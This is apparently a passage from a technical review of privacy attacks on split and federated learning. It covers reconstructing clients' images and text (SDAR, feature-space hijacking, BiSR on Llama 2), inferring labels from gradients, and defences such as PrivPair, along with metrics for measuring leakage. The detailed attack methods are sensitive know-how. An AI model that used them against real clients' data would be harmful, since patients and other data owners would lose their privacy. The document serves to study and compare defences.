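At the deepest of these cuts, PCAT's reconstructions are little better than a plain picture, while SDAR's error is about a third of PCAT's. UnSplit's error is about 0.066, and its images are unrecognizable at every cut.

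SDAR's error of 0.0212 corresponds to a PSNR of about 17 decibels, far from the exact recovery that some gradient attacks achieve. In the examples Zhu and colleagues show, the objects remain recognizable even at the seventh block, so an attacker could tell what a photograph shows but could not trust every detail.

Hiding the labels from the server barely protects the images. In the U-shaped variant, where the server must also simulate the client's last layers, the reconstruction error after the seventh block was 0.0247. PCAT's error rose to 0.0947, which is higher than that of a plain picture.

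A second team has confirmed that the attack works. *LightSplit* (May 2026) ran SDAR on the U-shaped variant with the cut after the fourth block and measured an error of 0.0076, close to the original 0.0085. The reconstructions had a structural similarity of 0.83, where identical images score 1.

SDAR also takes little compute. At the deepest cut, a training step with the attack took 0.174 seconds on half of one data-centre GPU, including the normal training, so all 20,000 steps would take just under an hour. UnSplit needed almost two hours for a single batch.

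SDAR tolerates a moderate mismatch between the server's simulator and the client's network, which suggests that clients gain little by keeping the design of their layers secret. Zhu and colleagues created the mismatch by copying the client's architecture without its skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The number and size of the layers stayed the same, so the server still had a good idea of the design. A server that knew only the size of the inputs and outputs might do worse.

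### Hijacking the client's layers

A malicious server can make the client adopt an encoding that the server already knows how to decode, so it doesn't have to imitate the client's own. Pasquini and colleagues call this a feature-space hijacking attack. The server needs unlabelled public data of the same kind as the client's, such as other photographs of faces, but it doesn't need to know the client's architecture or task.

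The server first trains an encoder and a decoder on the public data, so that the decoder can recover an image from the encoder's output. Meanwhile, a discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's outputs from the client's activations. The server then ignores the agreed loss and sends the client a gradient that makes its activations harder to distinguish from the encoder's outputs. Once the activations match those outputs, the decoder can recover the client's images from them too.

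In the two-weight network, suppose the server wants the client's weight to be 1, so that each activation equals the input. It knows from public data that the inputs average 2, but the client's activations average 1 because its weight is 0.5. The correct gradient at the cut in the earlier example was 6. The server sends −1 instead, as if a larger activation would reduce the loss. The client multiplies −1 by its input, 2, and at a learning rate of 0.01 its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.52. The server continues until the activations average 2, and can then read the inputs directly.

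Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, clothing, characters from many alphabets and celebrities' faces, cutting the network at four different depths. A deeper cut slowed the attack but barely changed the final error. The attack needed fewer than 1,000 training steps to reconstruct digits and clothing accurately, and about 3,000 for faces. The server can prolong training if necessary, because in the standard protocol the clients rely on it to report how well the model is doing.

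The public data don't have to match the client's closely. In one test, the server used celebrity photographs, mostly of adults in a fairly narrow age range, to attack a more varied collection of faces. It still reconstructed infants and greyscale pictures, neither of which appeared in its data. In another test, the server's public data lacked one of the ten digits. The server still reconstructed that digit with only slightly larger errors, unless the missing digit was zero, whose shape has less in common with the others.

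The server can also try to infer a single attribute instead of the whole image. It replaces the decoder with a simple classifier and steers the client towards activations that reveal the attribute. In experiments with faces, the server identified the recorded gender with more than 90% accuracy, in fewer steps than a full reconstruction took.

Keeping the labels private does not prevent hijacking. In the U-shaped variant, the server can ignore the gradient from the client's last layers and return a forged one to the client's first layers. SplitFed is also vulnerable, and its larger batches may help the server train the discriminator.

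#### Whether clients can detect it

Pasquini and colleagues expected detection to be difficult, because a client has no copy of the server's layers. In the U-shaped variant, the client sees its own loss, but the server can keep that loss falling by training a separate set of layers while it hijacks the first layers.

Later detectors examine the gradients instead. An honest server's gradient depends on the labels, while the hijacker's comes from a discriminator that doesn't use them. A client can therefore send a batch with wrong labels and check whether the gradients change as they should. SplitGuard (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) works this way. *LightSplit* and a paper by Zhu and colleagues both cite it, along with a 2023 method that also inspects gradients, as evidence that clients can catch a hijacking server.

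The disagreement is therefore partly about what clients check. The loss can fall even when the server is dishonest, but the gradients can expose the attack. Clients have to run the test and detect the attack early, since the server may need only 1,000 steps. A server that knows about the test could try to adapt its gradients to pass it.

SDAR avoids this risk and reconstructs images almost as well. When Zhu and colleagues ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with the cut after the seventh block, the images recovered by hijacking were only slightly clearer than SDAR's. Hijacking also made the loss on the real task fall much more slowly. *LightSplit* therefore treats honest-but-curious servers as the main practical threat.

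### Deeper cuts, narrower layers and scarce data

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that split learning is inherently insecure. In their view, neural networks are smooth functions that are easy to invert, and splitting one provides only "security through obscurity". Their hijacking experiments support a narrower conclusion, because a client that detects forged gradients can stop training. SDAR strengthens their case because it needs no forged gradients. Defenders of split learning can still argue that clients should hold more layers, use narrower ones, or rely on suitable auxiliary data being hard for an attacker to obtain.

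#### Depth

Giving the client more layers makes SDAR less accurate. Moving the cut from the fourth to the seventh block raises the error about two and a half times, from 0.0084 to 0.0212, but it also raises the client's share of the network's parameters from 11% to 46%. Zaland and colleagues accept that deeper client networks may protect privacy better, but object that they defeat the purpose of moving computation to the server.

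Zhu and colleagues also tested cuts after the eighth and ninth blocks. With the cut after the ninth, the client has all 19 convolutional layers and the server has only the final layer, with 650 parameters. SDAR's error was still falling as training continued. A client with that much of the network would save almost no computation by using split learning and would still expose its images to some extent.

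Skip connections, as well as depth, affect how much of an image an attacker can recover. Without them, a network of the same depth had an error of 0.0350 after the seventh block, compared with 0.0212 for ResNet-20. Skip connections help information about the image pass through the layers, which helps both training and an attacker.

#### Width

Zhu and colleagues doubled and halved the number of filters in every layer and found that wider networks generally leaked more, even though the server had more weights to imitate. The effect was weak for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. With a wider cut layer, the client sends more activations, which contain more information about the image.

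This finding casts doubt on some earlier demonstrations. The original tests of PCAT used up to 512 filters per layer on CIFAR-10's small images, and the client never had more than four convolutional layers. ResNet-20 has 16 to 64 filters per layer. PCAT's weak results on ResNet-20 support the defenders' claim that researchers had chosen easy targets, but SDAR's results on it show that a standard, fairly narrow design is not enough to protect the data.

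Halving the filters would reduce the list after the seventh block to 2,048 numbers, fewer than in the original image. SDAR still worked on these narrower networks, though less well. Narrower layers therefore reduce the risk, but these results don't show a width at which reconstruction becomes impossible.

#### Auxiliary data

In the main experiments, the server had as many labelled images as the client, from the same dataset, but SDAR needs far fewer. When the server had a twentieth as many images as the client on CIFAR-10, SDAR's reconstruction error with the cut after the seventh block rose only from 0.0212 to 0.0297.

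Scarce auxiliary data hurt SDAR more on harder targets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel photographs, reducing the auxiliary data to a twentieth raised SDAR's error from 0.0419 to 0.0650 on the network without skip connections. UnSplit's unrecognizable images had an error of 0.0787 in the same setting, so SDAR lost most of its advantage.

Removing ten of CIFAR-100's 100 classes from the auxiliary data also raised SDAR's error on ResNet-20 from 0.0220 to 0.0329. SDAR cannot use images from classes outside the client's task, because the server's layers have no correct output for them. For example, a server could not simply use all the images in CIFAR-100 to attack a client that trains on CIFAR-10.

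The simulator also does worse when several clients hold different data. Zhu and colleagues divided the classes of Tiny ImageNet among ten clients that took turns to train, and the error on ResNet-20 rose from 0.0300 with a single client to 0.0419. The server knows which client sent each batch, so it could collect separate auxiliary data for each client.

These experiments address the objections about depth and width better than the one about data. They show that a server following the protocol can recover recognizable images through 15 client-side layers of a standard network. However, the server's auxiliary images always came from the same collection as the client's, whereas a real server might have photographs from other cameras, with different labels. The hijacking attack worked across different collections of faces, but its server could steer the client's encoding, which SDAR's server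 cannot do.

### Recent image results and medical data

The 2025 and 2026 papers mostly confirm the risk on standard image collections. In *LightSplit*'s tests, SDAR and FORA (the substitute attack described earlier) both produced identifiable images from unprotected CIFAR-10 activations. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* shows reconstructed CIFAR-100 images with ResNet-18, a larger network.

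Zaland and colleagues also reconstruct images in the U-shaped variant. They describe a curious server that knows the architecture of the client's layers and has data similar to the client's. However, their formula for training the decoder uses the client's actual weights to compute activations for the attacker's images. A server that can do this can generate as many image-activation pairs as it wants, which makes the attack much easier than SDAR. The result applies where the server can obtain the client's weights, for example by colluding with a client.

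There is less evidence on medical images. Pasquini and colleagues repeated the hijacking attack on two collections of close-up photographs of skin lesions and reported results consistent with those for faces. This shows that a malicious server can reconstruct at least one kind of medical image even when its public data come from a different collection.

SDAR's results are harder to apply to hospitals. Chest X-rays look more alike than the photographs in CIFAR-10, and large public collections of them exist, so a server could probably train a good simulator and decoder. But a low average error is weak evidence that a small tumour was reconstructed correctly, because the tumour covers few pixels. The decoder might leave it out, or add a plausible abnormality that it learned from other patients. A reconstruction could therefore reveal a patient's general anatomy and still be unreliable about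 the diagnosis.

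## Who learns the labels?

A label can be the most sensitive part of a record. Most people can learn little from a chest X-ray without a name on it, but they can understand the label "tuberculosis". Of the methods compared here, only standard split learning sends labels to the server, although a server can often infer labels it never receives.

### What the last layer's gradient reveals

The last layer of a classifier computes a score z for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

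p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is −log p_c, where c is the correct class. The rate at which this loss changes with each score is

p_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this rate is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class. *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) derives the rule in this form and uses it to recover labels.

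Suppose a network sorts X-rays into healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and assigns one patient's X-ray the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The patient has pneumonia, so the rates of change of the loss with respect to the three scores are (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). These numbers are also the gradient for the last layer's biases, and a federated client sends that gradient to the server. Only the number for pneumonia is negative, so the server learns that the label is pneumonia, even though the network rated healthy as most likely.

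Leaving out the biases does not hide the label, because the weight gradients have the same signs as the bias gradients, as *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) explains. If the inputs to the last layer are 2 and 1, the gradients for the three classes' weights are (1.4, 0.7), (−1.6, −0.8) and (0.2, 0.1). ReLU ensures that the inputs are never negative, so only the correct class's weights can have negative gradients.

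#### Batches and local steps

For a batch, each number in the bias gradient is the average probability of a class minus the share of examples that belong to it. If a batch has one healthy patient and three with pneumonia, and the average probabilities are 0.5 for healthy, 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.2 for tuberculosis, the gradient is (0.25, −0.45, 0.2). A negative number still proves that a class is present, but a positive number no longer proves that it is absent. The numbers for healthy and tuberculosis are both positive here, although one patient is healthy and none has tuberculosis.

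*Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) shows that the server could calculate the exact number of examples in each class if it also knew the network's outputs. In this batch, 4 × (0.5 − 0.25) gives one healthy patient, and 4 × (0.3 + 0.45) gives three with pneumonia. The server does not receive the outputs, so an attacker has to estimate them.

This can be easy early in training, when a network may give all classes similar probabilities. If the averages are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the same four patients produce the gradient (0.10, −0.42, 0.32). A server that assumes an average of one third for each class gets 0.93, 3.01 and 0.05 patients, which round to the correct counts of 1, 3 and 0.

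*AFGI* (2024) describes an earlier method, GradInversion, which finds the lowest value in each class's weight gradient and, for a batch of K images, picks the K classes with the lowest values. It always picks K different classes, so it must be wrong if a class occurs twice. Repeats are unlikely among a few images from a thousand classes, but with only two classes they are certain in any batch of three or more. *GDBR* (2024) attacks clients that encrypt only part of their gradient. It estimates the first layer's output and uses that to calculate forward to the gradient at the last layer, assuming that the first layer's outputs vary little within a batch.

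Even a perfect attack of this kind reveals only how many examples of each class are in a batch. The server may learn that three of the four patients in a hospital's batch have pneumonia, but not which three. In large-batch synchronous SGD, it could get these counts for every worker's batch at every step. A FedSGD client reveals at most one set of counts for its whole dataset, which the server can estimate again in later rounds.

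In FedAvg, the change in the biases combines several steps, and the probabilities shift between steps. This makes label counts less precise, but it does not protect a client whose examples all have the same label. With ordinary SGD, every step raises the bias for that class and lowers all the others, so the total change has the same pattern as the change from a single example. A clinic whose data came only from tuberculosis patients would reveal all their diagnoses.

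### Labels in split learning

In standard split learning, the server has the diagnosis for every record, not just the totals, so it doesn't need to infer any labels. Erdoğan and colleagues describe a third arrangement, besides the standard and U-shaped ones, in which the server stores the examples and the client only the labels. This could suit data whose inputs are less sensitive than their labels.

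In the U-shaped variant, the server sends activations to the client's last layers and receives a gradient in return. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, this doubles the communication in each training step, because activations and gradients each cross the network twice.

#### UnSplit's label inference

*UnSplit* includes an attack on labels, separate from its method for copying the client's first layers and recovering its inputs. The honest-but-curious server makes a copy of the client's last layer with random weights. For each possible label, the server computes the gradient this copy would produce from the activations it sent to the client. It then picks the label whose gradient is closest to the one the client sent back.

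Erdoğan and colleagues report that this attack inferred the labels with perfect accuracy. They assume that the client keeps only one layer after the server's part, that the server knows this layer's architecture and the number of labels, and that each gradient comes from a single example. They call the one-layer assumption simplistic but consider it plausible for clients that want to minimize their computation.

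The formula compares gradients for the weights of the client's last layer, so it also requires the client to send them. The signs of these gradients show the label, which is why a copy with random weights is good enough. But to continue backpropagation, the server needs only the gradient at the cut, which is the rates at which the loss changes with the activations the server sent. A client that sends only this gradient reveals less.

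Suppose that the last layer in the X-ray example has the weights (1, 0) for healthy, (0, 1) for pneumonia and (−1, −1) for tuberculosis. The gradient at the cut is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by its class's p − y:

0.7 × (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (−1, −1) = (0.6, −0.9)

A server that does not know the weights cannot read the label from these two numbers, but examples with the same label tend to have similar gradients. A second pneumonia patient with the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives (−0.1, −0.8), while a healthy patient with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives (−0.7, 0.1). The two pneumonia gradients point in much the same direction, away from the healthy patient's. The server can therefore group the examples and label each group if it knows one member's label. Erdoğan and colleagues mention a 2022 attack by Liu and Lyu that uses clustering and needs one labelled example per class.

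A larger batch does not mix these gradients, because the client sends one for each example instead of an average. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) studies a setting where several parties hold different information about the same people. It shows that an example's gradient at the class scores reveals its label, while success in inferring labels from batch-averaged gradients depends on the batch size.

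#### SDAR's label inference

SDAR, the attack that imitates the client's first layers, can also infer labels in the U-shaped variant. The server trains a second substitute for the client's last layers on labelled auxiliary images. It then runs the client's activations through its own layers and this substitute, and takes the prediction as the label. The prediction does not depend on averaged gradients, so the batches of 128 images in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments offered no protection.

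The substitute for the last layers easily overfits to the server's own images. To prevent this, the server replaces some of their labels at random during training, about one in five for ResNet-20. Without this step, label accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell sharply, in the worst case to almost zero.

The next table gives the share of private labels that SDAR and the earlier attack PCAT inferred correctly from ResNet-20. Random guessing would get 10% right with ten classes, 1% with 100 and 0.5% with 200.

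| Dataset | Classes | SDAR, 4 / 7 client blocks | PCAT, 4 / 7 client blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.6% / 98.7% | 88.7% / 15.5% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 94.9% / 96.2% | 24.3% / 18.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.2% / 73.8% | 45.3% / 2.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 41.2% / 37.2% | 33.3% / 1.0% |

Moving the first cut deeper barely affects SDAR's label accuracy. However, at the other end of the network, the client always kept only the output layer and a pooling step that averages activations over the image. These results do not show how well the attack would work if the client also kept several of the last convolutional layers.

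SDAR can infer only labels that a model can predict from the input. Anyone can recognize a dog in a CIFAR-10 photograph, but a diagnosis based on a blood test would be harder to infer from an X-ray. However, the network is trained to predict the client's labels, and Zhu and colleagues argue that the server's layers memorize information about the client's examples in the process. The better the joint model fits its training records, the more a server with a good substitute can learn about their labels.

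### When the labels are the text

Most language models learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it, so their labels are the input text shifted by one place. For the sentence "the patient has diabetes", the input is "the patient has" and the labels are "patient has diabetes", if each word is one token. A client that sends its labels therefore also sends nearly all of its text. For this reason, *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* says that the loss computation and labels must stay at the client.

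Split learning for language models is mostly used for fine-tuning, which adapts a model already trained on large amounts of public text. A law firm might want to fine-tune a model on its case files but lack the hardware to run the whole model, or the vendor might refuse to share it. In the U-shaped arrangement, the firm runs the first few and last few blocks of layers, and the vendor's server runs the rest.

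*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) identifies two obstacles to protecting the text in this arrangement. First, in next-token training, anything the server learns about the labels also helps it reconstruct the input. Second, fine-tuning changes a model's weights relatively little. The server usually has the pre-trained weights, either because they are public or because it supplied them, so withholding the fine-tuned weights hides little.

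#### How BiSR recovers the text

Their attack, BiSR, exploits both obstacles. The server is honest but curious, and it has the pre-trained model and some auxiliary text. It proceeds in three steps:

1. It runs the auxiliary text through the pre-trained version of the client's first blocks and trains a small decoder to recover the tokens from the activations. It then applies the decoder to the client's activations.
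2. It treats the decoded text as a guess at the labels. Using the pre-trained version of the client's last blocks, it adjusts the guess until it produces a gradient like the one the client returned.
3. It converts the improved guess into embeddings and adjusts them until the pre-trained first blocks produce activations like those the client sent. The tokens with the closest embeddings are the final reconstruction.

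The second step works on the labels and the third on the input. Labels and input contain almost the same text, so progress on one helps with the other. The activations also keep the tokens in order, so the server doesn't have to work out their order, as it would in many gradient attacks on text.

In the main experiments, the client held the first six and last five of Llama 2's 32 blocks and trained on two texts at a time. The table shows how closely the reconstructions matched the originals, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A perfect match scores 100%. The auxiliary text was a set of news articles in which the researchers had replaced names, dates and other sensitive details.

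| Private text | Decoder only | With gradient matching | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive details in news articles | 95.7% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 95.9% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 85.4% | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| Everyday practical questions | 82.8% | 89.3% | 95.8% |
| Programming tasks | 65.1% | 83.0% | 92.6% |

The decoder alone is very accurate on text that resembles its training data. It does worse on code, where using the gradients helps most. The full attack also scored 92.6% to 99.8% on GPT2-large and 86.5% to 100% on ChatGLM3-6B. In a separate test on GPT2-large, larger batches weakened the two matching steps but not the decoder.

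#### How little the withheld weights hide

Chen, Qin and colleagues also tested a decoder attack that used the architecture of the client's blocks but not their pre-trained weights. Its scores on Llama 2 ranged from 32.6% to 60.3%, compared with 65.1% to 95.9% for BiSR's decoder. The gap was largest for practical questions and small for programming tasks. Most of the risk to ordinary English text therefore came from the pre-trained weights being public.

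One experiment tested whether a client could protect itself by moving away from those weights. The client trained its own blocks on programming tasks for up to 24,000 steps before joint training began. BiSR scored 93.2% without this training and 95.1% after the longest run. It also scored 96.5% against Vicuna, a fine-tuned descendant of Llama 2, although the server used only Llama 2's original weights.

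A client that trained its blocks from scratch would avoid this weakness but lose the benefit of the pre-trained model. Chen, Qin and colleagues suggest, based on a comparison with image models, that the problem may be specific to language models. We can therefore infer little about randomly initialized image classifiers from the evidence on language models.

#### PrivPair's attempt to hide the activations

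*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a system in which several clients also send their updated first and last blocks to the server for averaging. The server then has the clients' actual fine-tuned weights, so it can run a client's activations through the rest of the model and read off the predicted tokens, which approximate the client's text. PrivPair, a defence from September 2026, is meant to make the server's copy of the model useless for this decoding.

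They argue that adding noise to the activations is a poor defence here because the server's decoder is the same predictor that training has to improve. Noise strong enough to defeat the decoder would also ruin the training.

PrivPair instead gives the client two small networks, called adapters, that never leave its machine. One changes the activations before the client sends them, and the other corrects what the server returns. Suppose the server's layers double a number, and the client wants to process the activation 1. It adds 5 and sends 6, the server returns 12, and the client subtracts 10 to get 2, the correct result. A server that continues the calculation with 12 will make the wrong prediction. In a real language model, the effect of the change is too complicated to undo exactly, so the client trains both adapters together on unrelated public text. The first adapter is trained to make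 the server's predictions wrong, and the second to restore the right ones. The server's layers stay fixed throughout, because training them on altered activations would make them unsuitable for normal use.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested PrivPair against BiSR on texts including banking requests and counselling dialogues. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure single-word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy at recognizing what banking customers wanted. Each cell shows the result without protection, then with PrivPair.

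| Model | BiSR on banking requests | BiSR on counselling dialogues | Accuracy on banking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.11 | 64.4% / 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 / 0.08 | 0.99 / 0.27 | 70.9% / 66.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.18 | 77.9% / 75.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 1.00 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.27 | 76.9% / 75.1% |

Running the activations through the rest of the model scored 0.65 to 0.71 on unprotected counselling dialogues and almost zero when PrivPair protected them. PrivPair lowered accuracy on banking requests by 2 to 4.5 percentage points. It also increased total training time by almost 40%, mostly because the adapters had to be trained first, so the percentage increase would be smaller in a longer run.

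These results show strong protection against the attacks tested, but BiSR's decoder was trained only on unaltered activations. Jin, Zhang and colleagues did not retrain it on altered ones, because the server cannot run the client's private adapter to create examples. That reasoning holds if each client has its own adapter and keeps it secret. But in their federated experiment, groups of clients shared adapters, so one dishonest member could give the server texts and their altered activations. A server could also train many adapters and build a decoder that works with all of them. BiSR already includes a decoder designed for unknown levels of noise, and nobody has reported whether a similar approach would defeat PrivPair.

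PrivPair leaves another way to recover the text. At the end of each round, the clients upload the updated weights of their first and last blocks. The first blocks contain the attention layers whose gradients *DAGER* uses to recover text in federated learning. Jin, Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks on these uploads from their study and refer to separate defences, such as secure aggregation and differential privacy.

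## Which method exposes more when model and data are the same?

The attacks described so far involved different networks, datasets and attackers, so their results cannot show which method would reveal more about the same patients. Li and colleagues, who recommend split learning for health care, compared the methods by how many numbers a client sends. By this count, federated learning reveals less than split learning when clients hold many examples, and more when they hold few.

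### Counting the numbers sent per example

Suppose a network has N_w parameters (weights and biases), a client has n_c examples, and the cut layer produces d activations per example. The numbers sent per example in one round are then

federated learning: N_w / n_c

split learning: d

Li and colleagues assume that the privacy risk is proportional to these numbers. On that assumption, the two methods are equally risky when a client has N_w / d examples. In their experiments, that number is 102 for three sets of medical images, 2,907 for hospital records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and 12,176 for eICU, a public collection of intensive-care records.

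They also consider ResNet-50, an image classifier with more than 23 million parameters. With a cut after the pooling layer, which they take to have 512 outputs, every hospital would need over 44,000 records to justify federated learning. Small specialist practices could never reach that number, so Li and colleagues consider split learning better for them. However, the pooling layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 outputs, which reduces the threshold to about 11,500 records. A cut there would also leave the server with only the final layer, so the practice would do nearly all the computation.

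The count gives a different picture of their own experiments, in which they divided each training set among five clients:

| Dataset | Examples per client | Federated learning: numbers per example | Split learning: numbers per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 17,999 | 13 | 2,304 |
| OrganAMNIST (abdominal scans) | 6,916 | 34 | 2,304 |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 2,392 | 98 | 2,304 |
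| Vanderbilt records | 5,257 | 35 | 64 |
| eICU records | 6,000 | 260 | 128 |

For Vanderbilt, the table counts all 26,283 patients. If a fifth of them were kept for testing, the federated figure would rise to 44.

Li and colleagues conclude that split learning reduces the privacy risk, but their count supports this only for eICU. In the other four cases, federated clients send fewer numbers per example than split learning clients, about 176 times fewer for PathMNIST. A PathMNIST image consists of 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers, so its 2,304 activations barely reduce the amount of data. The OrganAMNIST scans are greyscale and have 784 numbers each, about a third as many as their activations.

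The same count works for large-batch synchronous SGD if the worker's batch size replaces n_c, because a worker sends a new gradient for every batch. A larger dataset therefore lowers the count for a federated client but not for an SGD worker. With the PathMNIST network and batches of 256, a worker would send 919 numbers per image in each pass over its data. With batches of 64, it would send 3,675, more than a split-learning client would.

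### Why the count does not measure information

Li and colleagues concede that their count is "by no means a rigorous measure of data privacy". A client that sent every activation twice would double its count without revealing anything new.

A client that sends few numbers per training example can still leak a lot. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model that represents a text by its words, ignoring their order. If a word never occurs in a client's texts, the gradient for that word's weights is zero, so the server can see from the non-zero entries exactly which words the person has typed. If the model has 10,000 weights, one for each word, and a phone holds 20,000 messages, the phone sends only half a number per message, yet the server gets the person's complete vocabulary.

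Counting bits instead of numbers gives an upper limit on what can be revealed. If each number takes 32 bits, a PathMNIST client's update can hold an average of 418 bits per image, while each image takes up 18,816 bits, so one round cannot reveal all the images in full. The activations can hold 73,728 bits per image, so their size sets no useful limit.

Even 418 bits can reveal a lot, depending on what they encode. Singling out one person among eight billion takes 33 bits, and identifying one of PathMNIST's nine tissue types takes fewer than four. The average also doesn't measure each individual's exposure, because one unusual patient may contribute much more to an update than the others.

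### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a message reduces uncertainty about the data:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

H(X) is the entropy of the data X, which is the uncertainty about X in bits. H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the message Z. If a patient has one of four equally likely diagnoses, the entropy is 2 bits. If a message narrows the diagnosis to two of these, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

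Low mutual information protects against every attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Fano's inequality turns it into a minimum error rate. If an attacker has to pick the right patient from M equally likely ones, then

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 patients and 4 bits of mutual information, the attacker will be wrong at least half the time. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) derives two similar limits for split models that have finished training. One sets a minimum for the attacker's average reconstruction error, and the other uses a version of Fano's inequality to set a minimum for the worst-case error.

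High mutual information does not prove that an attack is practical. An encrypted scan may contain all the information in the original, but nobody can extract it in a reasonable time without the key. Mutual information is also hard to calculate for images, because that requires knowing how likely every possible image is.

#### What the data processing inequality can rank

The data processing inequality states that processing cannot add information. If someone computes Y from Z without looking at the data X again, then

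I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

McMahan and colleagues use the data processing inequality to show that federated updates can never contain more information than the raw data. They add that updates will generally contain much less, but this is an expectation about typical models and does not follow from the inequality. The inequality also applies to the activations sent in split learning, so comparing each method with raw data does not show which one exposes more.

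It is more useful for comparing the two messages. A split-learning server uses the activations and labels to compute the gradient for its own layers, which is part of what a federated client would send for the same examples and weights. In the two-weight network used earlier, the federated client sends the gradient (12, 2). The split-learning server can compute the 2 from the activation and the label, but not the 12, which requires the client's input.

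In Li and colleagues' PathMNIST network, the server's layers contain 232,393 of the 235,225 parameters. A split-learning server can therefore compute 99% of the federated gradient by itself, and it also receives separate activations for every image. It lacks only the 2,832 gradient values for the client's layers, which can hold about 5 bits per image.

A federated server still has two advantages over a split-learning server. It knows the weights of the early layers, which it needs to interpret activations, and it receives the gradient of the first layer, which the exact attacks on small batches use. How much of the federated gradient a split-learning server can work out also depends on where the network is cut. In the Vanderbilt network, the client holds nearly all the parameters, so the server could work out very little.

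Both advantages disappear if the server also obtains the client's weights before and after a training step, which could happen if the two servers in SplitFed share what they receive. The server can then reconstruct the whole federated gradient for that step and still has the activations, so split learning exposes at least as much as FedSGD. The attack in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* would then adjust a guessed input until it matches both the update and the activations. The paper's reconstructed images compare SplitFed with and without added noise, so they do not show how much easier this attack is than one on ordinary federated learning.

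### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in the data affects the probabilities of the possible messages. It requires some randomness in the messages, usually from noise the client adds.

Suppose the client in the two-weight network adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its activation. The activation is 0.5 times the input, so the Fisher information is (0.5 / 0.1)² = 25. Any unbiased attack, meaning one whose guesses average to the true input over many repetitions of the noise, must then have a mean squared error of at least 1/25, or 0.04. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) extends this limit to whole images by averaging the Fisher information over the input values.

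The same calculation applies if the client instead sends its gradient (12, 2) with the same noise on each number. For a small change in the input, the first number changes 15 times as much as the input and the second 2.5 times as much. The Fisher information is (15² + 2.5²) / 0.1² = 23,125, so a gradient from a single example reveals far more about the input than the activation does.

Averaging over n examples divides these rates by n and the Fisher information by n². With 31 examples, the Fisher information falls to about 24, just below the value for the activation, even if the attacker knows the other 30 examples. This gives a break-even size, as Li and colleagues' count does, but here the size depends on the weights, the data and the noise.

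The limit does not apply to attacks that use prior knowledge, because their guesses are biased towards typical data. For example, an attacker who always guesses that a patient is 50 makes no error when the patient is 50, however much noise the client adds. The SDAR attack, which learns to decode activations from similar images, has this kind of bias. The calculation also gives no useful minimum error for basic federated and split learning, because they add no noise.

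### Distance correlation

Distance correlation compares the distances between pairs of inputs with the distances between their activations. It is 1 if the two sets of distances are proportional, and 0 if the inputs and activations are statistically independent. Researchers can estimate it from a batch of examples without knowing the probability of every possible image, so it is much easier to use than mutual information.

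Reconstruction would be impossible if the messages were statistically independent of the data, but a low distance correlation does not guarantee this. Suppose a client sends two numbers for each patient, the age divided by 1,000 and a large random number. The distances between patients' messages depend almost entirely on the random number, so the distance correlation with age is low. The server can still multiply the first number by 1,000 to get the exact age.

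Pasquini and colleagues show that a malicious server can exploit this weakness. The server designs an encoding that has a low distance correlation with the inputs but still allows precise reconstruction, then steers the client's layers towards it.

Distance correlation also cannot rank the two methods directly, because it requires a separate message for each example, and a federated client sends a single update computed from many examples.

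### Experiments that train with both methods

A fair experiment would train the same network on the same clients' data with each method, then use the best available attack on each. Each attacker would have the same auxiliary data, plus everything the server normally receives under that method.

Akter, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction*, come close to this design. They trained small networks on eICU records and on two US health surveys, MEPS and NHANES, using federated averaging, split learning and a hybrid of the two. They then tested for leakage with a membership inference attack.

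The attacker in Akter and colleagues' study is an honest-but-curious server that sees the 32 cut-layer activations for each record. They took equal numbers of training and test records, computed their activations, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. They report the AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a random training record above a random test record, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

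| Method | eICU | MEPS | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Split learning | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Hybrid | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
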